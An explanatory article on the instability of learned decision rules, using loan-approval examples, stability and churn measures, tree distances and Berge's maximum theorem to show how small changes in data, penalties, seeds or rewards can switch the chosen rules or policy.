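# Why Learned Decision Rules Can Change When the Data or the Objective Changes Slightly

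## How rules are learned from data or extracted from a model

A learned decision rule is an if-then statement that a computer program derives from past cases. For example, a lender may refuse every applicant who missed two or more payments in the past year. A loan officer could have written that rule from experience, but a program can also derive it by comparing loans that borrowers repaid with loans that they did not. Such rules appeal to people who have to justify decisions, because each rule gives a reason for its prediction.

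When a program that learns decision rules is run again on slightly different records, it sometimes returns nearly the same rules and sometimes a very different set. The manual for scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library, lists this well-known weakness among the disadvantages of decision trees, a common form of rules. According to its *Decision Trees* section, small variations in the data might lead to a completely different tree.

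### From loan records to a decision

The German credit data, a standard teaching dataset, describes people who borrowed money and marks each one as a "good" or "bad" credit risk. The descriptions and marks together are the training data. Each person is one training record, each recorded property (such as income or loan size) is a feature, and the mark is the outcome label.

Someone must then specify what counts as a good model. That specification is the objective function, a quantity that the program tries to make as small or as large as possible. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, use a simple one:

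R = ℓ + λK

Here ℓ is the fraction of training records that the rules misclassify, K is the number of rules, and λ is a small penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule raises the score as much as misclassifying another 1% of the records. Suppose a lender has 1,000 old loans, and a set of two rules misclassifies 120 of them. The score is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. A third rule adds 0.01 to the penalty, so it lowers the score only if it reduces the number of errors by more than ten.

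The learner is the whole procedure that takes the training records and the objective and returns a model. This includes the search method, which can differ between learners with the same objective. The program of Angelino and colleagues examines or rules out every possible list of rules, so it can certify that its answer has the lowest score. Most tree-building programs choose one question at a time, which is faster but doesn't guarantee the lowest score.

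Training produces a model that typically gives the probability that a new applicant's loan will go bad. In a decision tree, this probability is the share of bad loans among the training records in the applicant's group. A threshold turns the probability into a decision. The usual default is 0.5, which means the lender refuses the loan if it is more likely to be bad than good.

That default ignores what the errors cost. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses the German credit data, where accepting a bad credit costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. If p is the probability of a bad loan, approving the applicant costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p, so refusing is cheaper whenever p is above one sixth. The threshold tuned to these costs was far below 0.5, and it improved the cost score on new loans by nearly a factor of two.

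The lender can change the threshold without changing the model. The scikit-learn manual page *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares predicting a probability and then acting on it to estimating the chance of rain and then deciding whether to take an umbrella. The lender can also include the cost of errors in the training objective. The textbook page *Cost-Sensitive Learning* explains that many learners accept weights that make errors on one class count for more during training. To apply these weights, the lender has to run the learner again, and may get different rules.

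### The same rules as a list and as a tree

An invented rule list for the lender might read:

```
if missed payments > 1 then refuse
else if income < 20,000 and loan > 10,000 then refuse
else approve
```

The first line whose condition holds decides the case. An applicant with no missed payments, an income of 18,000 and a request for 12,000 passes the first line, meets the second and gets a refusal. The same rules also fit into a small tree:

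```
missed payments > 1?
  yes: refuse
  no:  income < 20,000?
         yes: loan > 10,000?
                yes: refuse
                no:  approve
         no:  approve
```

Each question in the tree is a split, and each endpoint is a leaf. The tree needs three splits because the second line of the list joins two conditions. Angelino and colleagues note that every rule list is a decision tree and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list, so the term "rule set" can cover both.

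The tree also shows how the threshold affects decisions. Suppose that 20% of the past borrowers with no more than one missed payment, a low income and a small loan failed to repay. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to one sixth changes the decision for all applicants in this group from "approve" to "refuse". The splits stay the same, but the question about loan size no longer affects the decision.

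Published rule lists can be just as short. Angelino and colleagues learned a list of three rules and a default from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no new offence for everyone else. The researchers found such lists about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring tool. They also warn that their models are only predictive. A rule may pick out a group with a high rate of reoffending without identifying anything that causes it.

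### Rules extracted from another model

Many accurate models do not consist of readable rules. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic. To get extracted rules, researchers fit a second, simpler model that imitates the original and read the rules from it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes an early program of this kind, Trepan, which runs cases through a neural network and builds a decision tree from the outputs.

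*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a later method that first estimates from the training records what typical cases look like. It then generates new cases of that kind, labels them with the original model, and uses the labels to choose a split. To make each further split, it generates more cases that belong to that branch. The original model can be of any type, since the method only needs its outputs.

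A tree learned directly from data is judged by how well it predicts what happened to the borrowers. An extracted tree is judged by how well it matches another model's predictions, including the mistakes, and researchers call the degree of match its fidelity. On a prostate cancer dataset of 97 cases, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a forest that scored 0.749 against the true outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The tree scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions. This second score measures the tree's fidelity, not its accuracy in predicting patients' outcomes.

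Rules can also be extracted from a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that a program learns through reinforcement learning. The program looks for the actions that earn the highest total score under a reward function, so the decisions in a policy also depend on an objective. Bastani and colleagues took a policy that balances a pole on a cart by choosing left or right in each situation, and rewrote it as a decision tree.

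### Where a small change can enter

Organisations usually train a model more than once. A lender, for example, runs the learner again when new loans mature, when someone corrects an error in the old records, or when it revises its costs. During this retraining, a small change can affect the rules at four points.

The learned rules depend on both the objective and the data. If the lender raises the penalty per rule from 0.01 to 0.012, a third rule has to correct more than twelve errors in 1,000 loans, instead of more than ten, to be worth adding. Adding, removing or relabelling a single loan also changes the counts the learner uses.

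Random choices made during training can change the result even when the data and the objective stay fixed. Scikit-learn's decision tree program shuffles the features before each split (*Help on class DecisionTreeClassifier in module sklearn.tree.tree*). If two splits improve the objective equally, the program keeps the one it meets first, as Lemaître (2018) explained on the project's mailing list in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?* The order depends on the seed, a number that fixes all the random choices of a run. The program repeats its result if the seed, data and settings stay the same, but a different seed may produce a very different tree from the same records. *Decision Trees*, a textbook's companion notebook, shows this by training the same model twice.

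Finally, the rules can change during extraction, even if the original model stays the same. The program that imitates the model works from a random sample of artificial cases, so a different sample can produce different rules.

All four kinds of change affect how the rules are produced. Changing the input to a finished model leaves its rules the same. Under the rules above, an applicant with an income of 18,000 and no missed payments is refused a loan of 10,500 but granted one of 9,900. That difference may be a good reason to examine the cut-off closely, but every other applicant still gets the same answer. If a change in the training records shifts the cut-off from 10,000 to 9,000, the answer changes for everyone who asks for an amount between the two figures and meets the other conditions.

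The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction in computer security, classifying attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of the system's life cycle. Evasion attacks alter an input to change a finished system's response (SecurityWeek, reporting on an earlier edition). The OECD's summary of the 2025 edition mentions stop signs that a system classified as speed limit signs. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. Slides by Vassilev for NIST suggest that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough to induce failures in generative AI systems, which are far larger than a lender's tree. A wrong training record has the same effect on the learner whether someone added it deliberately or by mistake, so accidental changes need the same attention as hostile ones.

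### Turney's manufacturing case

*Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (published in 1995) gives an early example from industry of how unstable rules affect the people who use them. Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, and his group used decision trees to generate rules that predicted when a manufacturing process would have a low yield, meaning too small a share of acceptable products. Process engineers read the rules for clues to the causes of low yield, which they often had good reason to believe were fairly constant over time. Yet new batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees. The engineers lost confidence in them, even when Turney's group could show that the trees predicted accurately.

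Turney does not name the industry there and gives no figures for how much the trees differed. The case shows that the problem arose in practice and mattered to the users, but not how common or how large it was. A related paper by Turney, *Data Engineering for the Analysis of Semiconductor Manufacturing Data*, describes work in several chip plants to find rules such as "if machine number 3 is used, the wafer will be rejected". An engineer given that rule would inspect machine number 3. If the next tree points to a silicon supplier instead, the engineer has to wonder whether the inspection was worth making.

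The same paper offers a partial explanation. Many measurements in a plant rise and fall together, so they can be interchangeable in a tree, and minor variations in the data decide which one appears. The data also contained few independent cases. Engineers might have 1,200 measurements from test sites on the wafers, but with 120 in each production batch, an analysis by batch had only ten cases to learn from. Turney's group often had several hundred candidate features. With so few cases and so many features, many different trees can fit equally well, which probably contributed to the instability. Turney does not make that connection himself, although he names larger samples as one way to make a learner more stable.

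A tree can also change because the factory has changed. *Explainable AutoML (xAutoML) with adaptive modeling for yield enhancement* (2024) describes how subtle changes in a chip-making process shift the data over time. A new tree could then correctly reflect a new fault. Turney wanted stable learners mainly to help engineers detect such changes. If small fluctuations in the data cause only small changes in the rules, a large change in the rules is evidence of a large change in the process, so engineers can monitor the process by comparing successive trees. If the learner is unstable, they can learn very little from a new tree. Dwyer and Holte (2007) open *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* with the example of Turney's engineers, and similarly argue that the knowledge people extract from an unstable learner's model may be unreliable.

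High accuracy could not settle the matter for the engineers, because two trees can predict low yield equally well from different measurements, and neither has to identify a cause. People still act on such trees. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a later project in which engineers at a chip manufacturer received a small tree built using information from a neural network. The factors it highlighted included certain pressures and acid concentrations. After tighter control of some of these factors, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

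Like Turney's engineers, anyone who relies on learned rules may find that retraining produces different-looking rules with about the same accuracy. Either something in the world has changed, or a small difference in the records, the objective, the seed or the extraction has led the learner to a different but also adequate rule set. How can one tell which happened, how large can the second effect be, and when does it matter for later decisions?

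## What sensitivity means and how it is measured

We need to know how much a learner's output moves when its inputs barely change in order to tell a real change in the world from an accident of retraining. "Sensitivity" has a definite meaning only when we specify what changes, by how much, and which output we compare before and after.

The change, or perturbation, may be a deleted record, a corrected label, a different penalty per rule or a new seed. Measured sensitivity depends on the size of the change as well as its kind. Deleting one loan from 1,000 removes 0.1% of the data. Many researchers instead draw a bootstrap sample by picking 1,000 loans at random from the 1,000, with repeats allowed. This leaves out about 37% of the loans, so a learner that seems stable after single deletions may seem unstable across bootstrap samples.

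Retraining can change the size of the errors, the decisions, the rules as written, or the answer that a particular person gets. A learner can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another.

### Changes in the loss

The loss is the penalty for a single prediction, for example 0 for a correct one and 1 for a wrong one. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define stability by how much the loss changes when one training record goes missing. Let h be the model that a learner builds from n records, and h₋ᵢ the model that it builds without record i. The learner has uniform stability β if

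|loss(h, z) − loss(h₋ᵢ, z)| ≤ β

for every possible training set of n records, every deleted record i and every case z. Hypothesis stability is less demanding. It requires only that the average of this difference, over random training sets and random new cases, is at most β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a learner stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so that twice as many records halve the possible change.

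They wanted these definitions in order to prove that a learner generalises, meaning that its error on new cases stays close to its error on the training records. For a learner with uniform stability β and losses between 0 and M, they prove that

error on new cases ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 1/n. With 1,000 records, the error on new cases is then at most about 0.20 above the training error. With 100,000 records, the margin falls to about 0.02.

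This result is rarely useful for rules that answer yes or no. If every loss is 0 or 1, removing one record changes the loss on a given case by either 0 or 1, so β is also 0 or 1. A learner with β = 0 returns the same function whatever the data. If β = 1, the bound exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the error rate. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore turn to models that compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In a support vector machine, for example, removing one record changes the score of any case by at most κ²/(2λn), where λ is the weight of a penalty on complicated scoring functions and κ limits the size of the inputs.

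The type of penalty also affects stability. Lasso fits a linear formula with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) shows that Lasso's uniform stability is about as bad as possible, and describes this as common to all learners that favour sparse models. Short rule lists also ignore most features, so the sparsity that makes them readable may also make them unstable.

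More learners can achieve hypothesis stability. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, decides a case by a majority vote of the k most similar training records. Deleting a record can change the decision only for cases that had it among their k neighbours, so the probability that a new case gets a different decision is at most k/n, where n is the number of training records. With five neighbours and 1,000 records, this limit is 0.5%.

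### Changes in the decisions

The simplest way to compare two models is to count the cases that they decide differently. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines this disagreement rate, also known as churn, as

C(h₁, h₂) = (number of cases where h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)) / (number of cases)

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of sensitivity. Suppose one model is right on 90% of cases and its successor on 91%. The two disagree on 1% of cases if the successor keeps every correct answer and adds some, but on 19% if they never err on the same case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

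When there are two possible decisions and the loss is 0 or 1, the loss on a case changes exactly when the decision does. Bousquet and Elisseeff's hypothesis stability therefore limits the expected share of cases on which the decision changes after one training example is deleted.

The result also depends on the cases used for the comparison. Suppose that two yes/no features match in 98% of a lender's records, and that one tree uses only the first feature and another only the second. The trees disagree on 2% of real applicants, but on half of artificial cases that combine the feature values at random. Turney prefers artificial cases because they show that the trees contain different rules. This suits engineers who read a tree to find causes, but a lender who wants to know how many applicants will get a different decision needs real cases.

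A disagreement rate describes a whole population and hides how unevenly the changes fall. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, therefore measure self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learner, trained on different samples of the same size, agree about a given case x:

SC(x) = P(h₁(x) = h₂(x))

To estimate it, they train B models on bootstrap samples and count the B₀ models that answer "no" and the B₁ that answer "yes":

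SC(x) ≈ 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, SC(x) is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.67 for a vote of 80 to 21, and 0.495 for a vote of 51 to 50. In the last case, the decision depends almost entirely on which model the organisation happens to use. Cooper and colleagues found people at both ends of this range in real criminal records. Averaging 1 − SC(x) over all cases gives the expected disagreement rate between two of the models.

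Self-consistency can be measured without knowing the true outcome. This is useful for a lender, who never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But a learner can be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong, because all 101 models may make the same mistake.

### Changes in the written rules

People who read a tree notice its questions before its decisions. Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, measure structural distance by comparing two trees from the top down:

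- If both trees ask the same question at the top, the question adds nothing to the distance, and the comparison moves on to the two branches.
- If the questions differ, or only one tree has a leaf at that point, the distance grows by the number of all questions and leaves from there down, in both trees.
- If both trees have a leaf there, the distance grows by 0 when the decisions match and by 2 when they differ.

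A full tree with B levels of questions has 2^(B+1) − 1 questions and leaves in total, so the distance between two such trees can reach 2^(B+2) − 2. When B = 2, the maximum is 14.

Now take two trees that refuse a loan only if conditions A and B both hold:

```
A?                        B?
  no:  approve              no:  approve
  yes: B?                   yes: A?
         no:  approve              no:  approve
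         yes: refuse               yes: refuse
```

The two trees give every applicant the same answer, so their disagreement rate is 0. Their top questions differ, and each tree has two questions and three leaves, so the distance is 5 + 5 = 10 out of 14. Changing the leaf for "A yes, B no" in the left tree from "approve" to "refuse" adds only 2 to the distance, even though every applicant who meets A but not B is then refused.

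Cut-offs raise a similar difficulty, because the distance does not depend on how far they move. In the lender's tree that asks about missed payments, income and loan size, moving the last cut-off from 10,000 to 9,000 produces a distance of 6, since that question and its two leaves count once in each tree. Moving it to 9,999 produces the same distance, although it would change the decision for hardly any applicants.

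Before Hara and Yoshida proposed their measure, Turney objected that measures of this kind treat logically equivalent trees as different and depend on how the model is written down, so they cannot compare a tree with a neural network. Hara and Yoshida regard treating equivalent trees as different as an advantage, because a reader can't easily check that two differently built trees are equivalent, and a measure of interpretability should reflect that. Both positions are reasonable, since Turney wanted to know whether the learner had found the same concept, while Hara and Yoshida wanted to know whether a reader would recognise the tree.

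A coarser measure is feature overlap, which *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* (Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2018) defines as the number of features that two models share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The two trees above have an overlap of 1, the maximum, even though their distance is 10. The same ratio can be applied to whole rules. Two lists of three rules each that share two rules contain four distinct rules, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Guidotti and Ruggieri point out that comparing only the number of features is less informative, because two models can use the same number of features but share few of them.

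The reverse of the two-tree example is a pair of models with equal error that fail different people. Consider 1,000 past loans:

| Borrower | Loan went bad | Loan repaid |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 200 | 0 |
| A yes, B no | 150 | 150 |
| A no, B yes | 150 | 150 |
| A no, B no | 0 | 200 |

A tree that refuses everyone who meets A misclassifies 300 of these loans, and so does a tree that refuses everyone who meets B. Anyone who monitors only the error rate would see no difference between the two trees, but the trees disagree about the 600 borrowers who meet exactly one condition. This is the most that two trees with 30% error rates can disagree.

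### Changes for one person

An applicant cares whether their own application would have been decided differently. For a person x, we test this by checking whether h(x) equals h₋ᵢ(x) for each record i that the lender might have lacked. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) attributes the study of this problem, under the name "leave-one-out unfairness", to Black and Fredrikson. The word "unfairness" reflects a moral objection that whether someone gets a loan should not depend on whether the lender's data included one stranger's record.

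Testing the effect of deleting each of 1,000 records in turn takes 1,001 training runs, including one on the full data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, warns that this comparison assumes a learner that makes no random choices. If changing the seed alone can reverse a person's decision, a reversal after a deletion doesn't show that the deletion caused it. One then has to estimate the probability of refusal over many seeds, with and without the record, and compare the two. For a person whose probability of refusal is near 50%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 runs. Doing so for every deletion from 1,000 records would take 2.5 million runs.

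*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes a way to find the predictions most likely to flip on retraining that takes less computation. It trains one extra model on a bootstrap sample and ranks cases by how far the two models' predictions differ. On eight chemistry datasets, the top of this ranking included more of the predictions that flipped than the top of a ranking by a single model's own uncertainty. The test does not show how well the method works for a lender's small tree.

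For some models that compute scores, it is possible to guarantee that removing any one training record won't change a decision. For a support vector machine with κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 training records, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound shows that removing one record changes a score by at most 0.005. Anyone whose score is further than that from the threshold therefore keeps the same decision. Ordinary trees have no comparable margin, because removing a record can change a split and send an applicant to a different leaf with a very different score.

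### Average and worst case

Each deletion may have a different effect, so one also has to decide how to combine the results. Varma and Yoshida introduced average sensitivity in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms* (2019), which deals with networks of points and links. Hara and Yoshida apply it to trees:

average sensitivity = (1/n) × [d(h, h₋₁) + d(h, h₋₂) + … + d(h, h₋ₙ)]

Here d is their tree distance, though a disagreement rate would also work. Worst-case sensitivity takes the largest of the n distances instead of the mean. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Maximum Matching Problem* (2020) uses this stricter version and notes that it is never smaller than the mean.

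Average and worst-case sensitivity can differ greatly. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 deletions do not change the lender's tree, and the other ten replace the tree that tests A first with the one that tests B first. The average sensitivity is 0.1 and the worst case is 10. The average is the expected change if a random record is lost, but the worst case is the better guide if someone might choose which record to corrupt.

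High average sensitivity can come from the problem rather than the algorithm. In an example from the graph literature, two equally long routes connect two points on a ring, and the algorithm must return one of them. Deleting a random link breaks the chosen route half the time, and any algorithm must then switch to the other. The same may happen in rule learning when two very different rule sets fit the data equally well.

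Random choices during training complicate the definition again. Hara and Yoshida first compare the probabilities of the trees that the learner might return before and after a deletion. They use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance between paired trees over all ways of matching the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a learner picks the A-first tree or the B-first tree by a coin toss, both before and after the deletion. The earth mover's distance is then 0 because the probabilities have not changed, but two separate runs return different trees half the time. Hara and Yoshida therefore also measure the distance with the random seed held fixed, which is more informative about the particular tree a user has.

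### Which kinds of stability imply others

Uniform stability implies hypothesis stability, because a limit on every case is also a limit on the average. Both limit how far the overall error rate can move, but hypothesis stability does so only on average over training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff state this a little too broadly, because their "error stability" requires a limit for every training set. A limit on the error rate's movement does not imply either uniform or hypothesis stability. In the table of 1,000 loans, replacing A with B changes 60% of the decisions but leaves the error rate at 30%.

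Two trees with a structural distance of 0 make the same decision in every case. Trees a small distance apart can still disagree on most applicants, because a single changed leaf may hold most of them, and trees that agree on every case can be far apart in structure. If two retrained models disagree on 1% of cases on average, at most 10% of people can face a 10% or greater chance of getting different decisions from them. The average does not identify those people.

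The guarantees about loss do not extend to the written rules. For example, a learner might always produce a tree that refuses applicants who meet both A and B, but tests A first if the number of training records is even and B first if it is odd. Every deletion replaces the tree, so the average sensitivity is 10. But the decisions stay the same, so the loss does too, and the learner has uniform stability with β = 0. This learner is artificial, but it meets all the conditions of Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem. A lender relying on the theorem could expect errors on new loans to resemble errors on old ones, but would have no reason to expect the same tree next year. Hara and Yoshida reject loss stability as a tool for stabilizing trees because it concerns only the value of the loss.

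A learner can predict well without being uniformly stable. For example, a learner that chooses between two fixed rules can switch when a single record is deleted, which makes β equal to 1. With enough records, each rule's training error will still be close to its error on new cases.

### Does a tree with more leaves change less?

*Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression* (Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev, 2019) claims that the hypothesis stability of a tree with v leaves is at most 1/v. If so, deleting one record would change, on average, at most 2% of the decisions of a 50-leaf tree. The paper concludes that larger trees tend to be more stable.

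The proof uses the fact that each training record lies in one leaf, where the majority of records decides the outcome. Removing a record can change the majority only in its own leaf, so a new case can get a different decision only if it lands in that leaf. In the proof, the average probability of landing there is 1/v.

This reasoning assumes that the tree's splits and cut-offs stay the same after the deletion, and that only the majority in one leaf can change. In practice, the splits are chosen using the training records, so removing one record can change every leaf. Arsov and colleagues compare a leaf to the group of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier, but that classifier finds neighbours using a fixed measure of similarity, whereas the way a tree groups cases depends on the training records.

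Suppose that a learner can split the table of 1,000 loans on only one question and picks the one with the fewest errors. A and B tie at 300 errors, and the learner keeps A because it tries A first. If one bad loan is deleted, from a borrower who met A but not B, splitting on A still misclassifies 300 of the remaining loans, while splitting on B misclassifies 299. The learner switches to B, and 60% of applicants get a different decision. The deleted record's leaf held only 50% of applicants, which equals 1/v for two leaves.

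A single deletion of this kind refutes a step in the proof, but it may not refute the theorem, which concerns an average, because exact ties may be rare. A learner that splits on A when the number of records is even and on B when it is odd does refute the theorem, since every deletion changes about 60% of its decisions. The claim therefore does not hold for all tree learners. The proof does not establish whether it holds for ordinary learners, which choose splits by their score.

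Even with a fixed partition, a random training record and a random new case share a leaf with probability 1/v only if all v leaves hold equal shares of the cases. If one leaf holds 90% of cases and the other 10%, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for two equal leaves.

The experiments of Arsov and colleagues do not support the claim. They trained trees on 20 artificial records and listed between 8 and 256 leaves, but 20 records can fill at most 20 leaves, so the larger numbers were presumably maximums. Estimated hypothesis stability improved from 0.048 to 0.026 as the number of leaves rose. If the listed numbers are taken literally, the result for 64 leaves was 0.042, well above the limit of 1/64, or about 0.016. They also claim the 1/v limit for the change in loss on the deleted record, but they measured values between 0.55 and 0.90 for that change.

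Counting a tree's leaves therefore cannot replace retraining the tree and comparing the results. In the loan example, one record could change so many decisions because two splits were tied. A tree with more leaves has more splits where a tie or near-tie can occur.

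## Why the best rule can switch when the objective barely moves

In the loan table above, deleting one record broke a tie between two questions and changed 60% of the decisions. A slight change to the objective can have the same effect even if the data stays the same.

Suppose that a lender's 1,000 past loans leave two serious candidates, called Set A and Set B. Set A has three rules and misclassifies 18% of the loans. Set B has six rules and misclassifies 15%. With a penalty of λ per rule, as in the objective of Angelino and colleagues, the scores are

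score of Set A = 0.180 + 3λ

score of Set B = 0.150 + 6λ

and the lower score wins.

| Penalty per rule (λ) | Set A | Set B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.1950 | 0.1800 | Set B |
| 0.0099 | 0.2097 | 0.2094 | Set B |
| 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | Tie |
| 0.0101 | 0.2103 | 0.2106 | Set A |
| 0.0150 | 0.2250 | 0.2400 | Set A |

When the penalty rises from 0.0099 to 0.0101, the best achievable score rises by less than 0.001, from 0.2094 to 0.2103. But the lender's best rule set switches from six rules with 150 errors on the past loans to three rules with 180. The two sets disagree on at least 30 of the 1,000 loans, and on as many as 330 if they never err on the same loan.

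On a graph of score against penalty, each candidate is a straight line whose slope is its number of rules. The best achievable score follows whichever line is lowest, so it bends without a jump at 0.010, where the lines cross. The chosen rule set changes abruptly there because the learner can't return something halfway between Set A and Set B. If the learner were choosing a number x to minimise (x − a)², the best x would be a, so a small change in a would move it only slightly.

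Other candidates may or may not make the jump smaller. A five-rule set with an error of 0.162 scores 0.212 at the crossing and doesn't win at any penalty, so the learner still goes directly from six rules to three. A four-rule set with an error of 0.166 would win at penalties between 0.008 and 0.014, so the learner would go from six rules to four, then to three.

Raising the penalty never increases the number of rules in the best set. A higher penalty worsens the score of a longer set more than that of a shorter one, so a set that already beats every longer set continues to beat them. If every candidate has between one and ten rules, the length of the best set can therefore change at most nine times as the penalty rises.

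### How large a score gap protects the winner

The score gap, the difference between the best candidate and the runner-up, limits how much change the winner can withstand. Let the winner have score s and let the gap be g, so that every other candidate scores at least s + g. Now change the objective in such a way that no candidate's score moves by more than d. Then:

- the old winner scores at most s + d
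- every other candidate scores at least s + g − d

If g is greater than 2d, then s + g − d is greater than s + d, and the old winner still has the lowest score. The gap has to exceed 2d because the winner's score may rise by d while the runner-up's falls by d.

At a penalty of 0.005, Set B leads by 0.015. Raising the penalty by 0.0002 adds 0.0012 to Set B's score and 0.0006 to Set A's, so d is 0.0012. The gap is well above 2d, which is 0.0024, so Set B remains the best. At a penalty of 0.0099, the gap is only 0.0003, so the proof doesn't guarantee that Set B would remain the best after the same increase.

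The winner can stay the same even when the gap is smaller than 2d, because the outcome depends on how far the scores move relative to each other. A change that adds the same amount to every score never alters the winner. In the example, both scores rise with the penalty, and Set B's lead shrinks by only three times the increase in the penalty. Starting from a penalty of 0.005, Set B therefore wins until the penalty has risen by 0.005. The 2d condition guarantees this only for increases below 0.00125.

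By the same reasoning, a lender who keeps the old rules after a switch loses at most 2d, because after the change the old rules score at most s + d and no candidate scores less than s − d. Any new winner must also have scored within 2d of the old one before the change.

The proof holds whatever made the scores move, so it also covers changes to the training records. But it assumes that the learner finds the lowest score. A program that picks one split at a time isn't guaranteed to do that, so its output can change even when there is a wide gap between the scores of whole trees.

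### Berge's maximum theorem

The penalty example is a simple case of the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge first proved in 1959. The theorem covers problems of choosing the best option from a set when the objective depends on an adjustable setting such as λ. It requires the objective to change continuously with both the setting and the option. The set of options must be compact, which in ordinary geometry means closed and bounded, and must not change abruptly as the setting changes. A finite list of rule sets is always compact.

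Under these conditions, the best achievable score changes continuously with the setting. The theorem also implies that if the setting approaches some value and the winners along the way approach some option, that option is also a winner at that value. This property is called upper hemicontinuity.

In the penalty example, Set B alone is best below 0.010, Sets A and B tie at 0.010, and Set A alone is best just above it. The theorem rules out a set becoming best after a small enough change in the penalty unless it was already best or tied for best. It does allow a tied set to stop being best after any increase, however small. If each setting has only one best set, the choice changes continuously, which for a finite list of rule sets means it doesn't change at all.

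The condition on the set of options matters in practice because a lender may limit the number of rules instead of penalising each one. With a limit of six rules, Set B has the lowest error, 0.150. Lowering the limit to five makes Set A the best option, with an error of 0.180, so the lowest achievable error jumps along with the choice of rules.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives a comparable example. An agent can collect a reward of 10 in one room if it moves faster than a treadmill in its way. Otherwise, it can only get a reward of 1 in another room. When the agent is barely faster than the treadmill, a slight increase in the treadmill's speed puts the larger reward out of reach. The best route then changes and the achievable reward falls from 10 to 1, even though the rewards in the rooms stay the same.

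### Rewards and policies

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies Berge's theorem to reward functions and the policies they produce. The paper is mainly about large language models, but its theorems cover reinforcement learning in general.

In this setting, later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If no single reward changes by more than r, the total that any given policy collects changes by at most

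r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

and the best achievable total can't change by more than that either. Xu proves this limit for the optimal value of every action in every situation, and notes that it is a standard result.

Optimal actions can change much more abruptly than the values they achieve. Xu uses Berge's theorem to show that the set of optimal actions in each situation is upper hemicontinuous in the reward. If every situation has exactly one optimal action under the current reward and all nearby rewards, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward.

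If two actions tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can change the policy abruptly. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount ε and works backwards to a reward function that produces exactly those values. The new reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but however small ε is, the action whose value was raised becomes the only optimal one.

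The policy still jumps if it chooses between tied actions with equal probability. If two actions are tied, each has a probability of 1/2, but a tiny change in the reward that breaks the tie raises the probability of one to 1. Xu proves that the policy changes gradually if training also rewards randomness, which gives every action some probability.

For a numerical example, take an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that has to choose between two routes and stay on the one it picks. The north route pays 1.000 per step and the south route pays 1.001. Dividing each by 1 − 0.99 gives the totals. Then someone takes 0.002 per step from the south route:

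| | North total | South total | Best total | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100.0 | 100.1 | 100.1 | South |
| After | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | North |

The south route's total falls by 0.2, which equals Xu's limit of 0.002 / 0.01. The best total falls by only 0.1, because the agent can go north instead. The reward has changed by 0.2% and the best total by 0.1%, but the agent takes a different route for the whole journey. A deduction of 0.0005 per step would not have changed the policy, because the south route would still have the higher total.

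A discount factor close to 1 makes Xu's limit large, but it doesn't always make the policy more sensitive. With γ = 0.9, the original totals would be 10 and 10.01, and the routes would still tie after a deduction of 0.001 per step, because the discount factor scales the gap between the totals and the effect of the deduction equally.

The discount factor γ does matter when the gap between the routes comes from a single reward. Suppose both routes give a reward of 1.000 per step, and the north route adds a one-time bonus of 0.1 at the start. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.001 per step on the south route cancels the bonus. With γ = 0.9, it takes an extra 0.01 per step.

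How often policies jump in practice depends on how often actions tie or nearly tie. Ingebrand and colleagues describe the relationship between rewards and optimal policies as "piece-wise continuous with sparse discontinuities". In their example, an agent earns c times its horizontal position. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so a small change in c can change the best direction only when c is near zero. They accept that exceptions can be contrived but say they do not observe any in practice.

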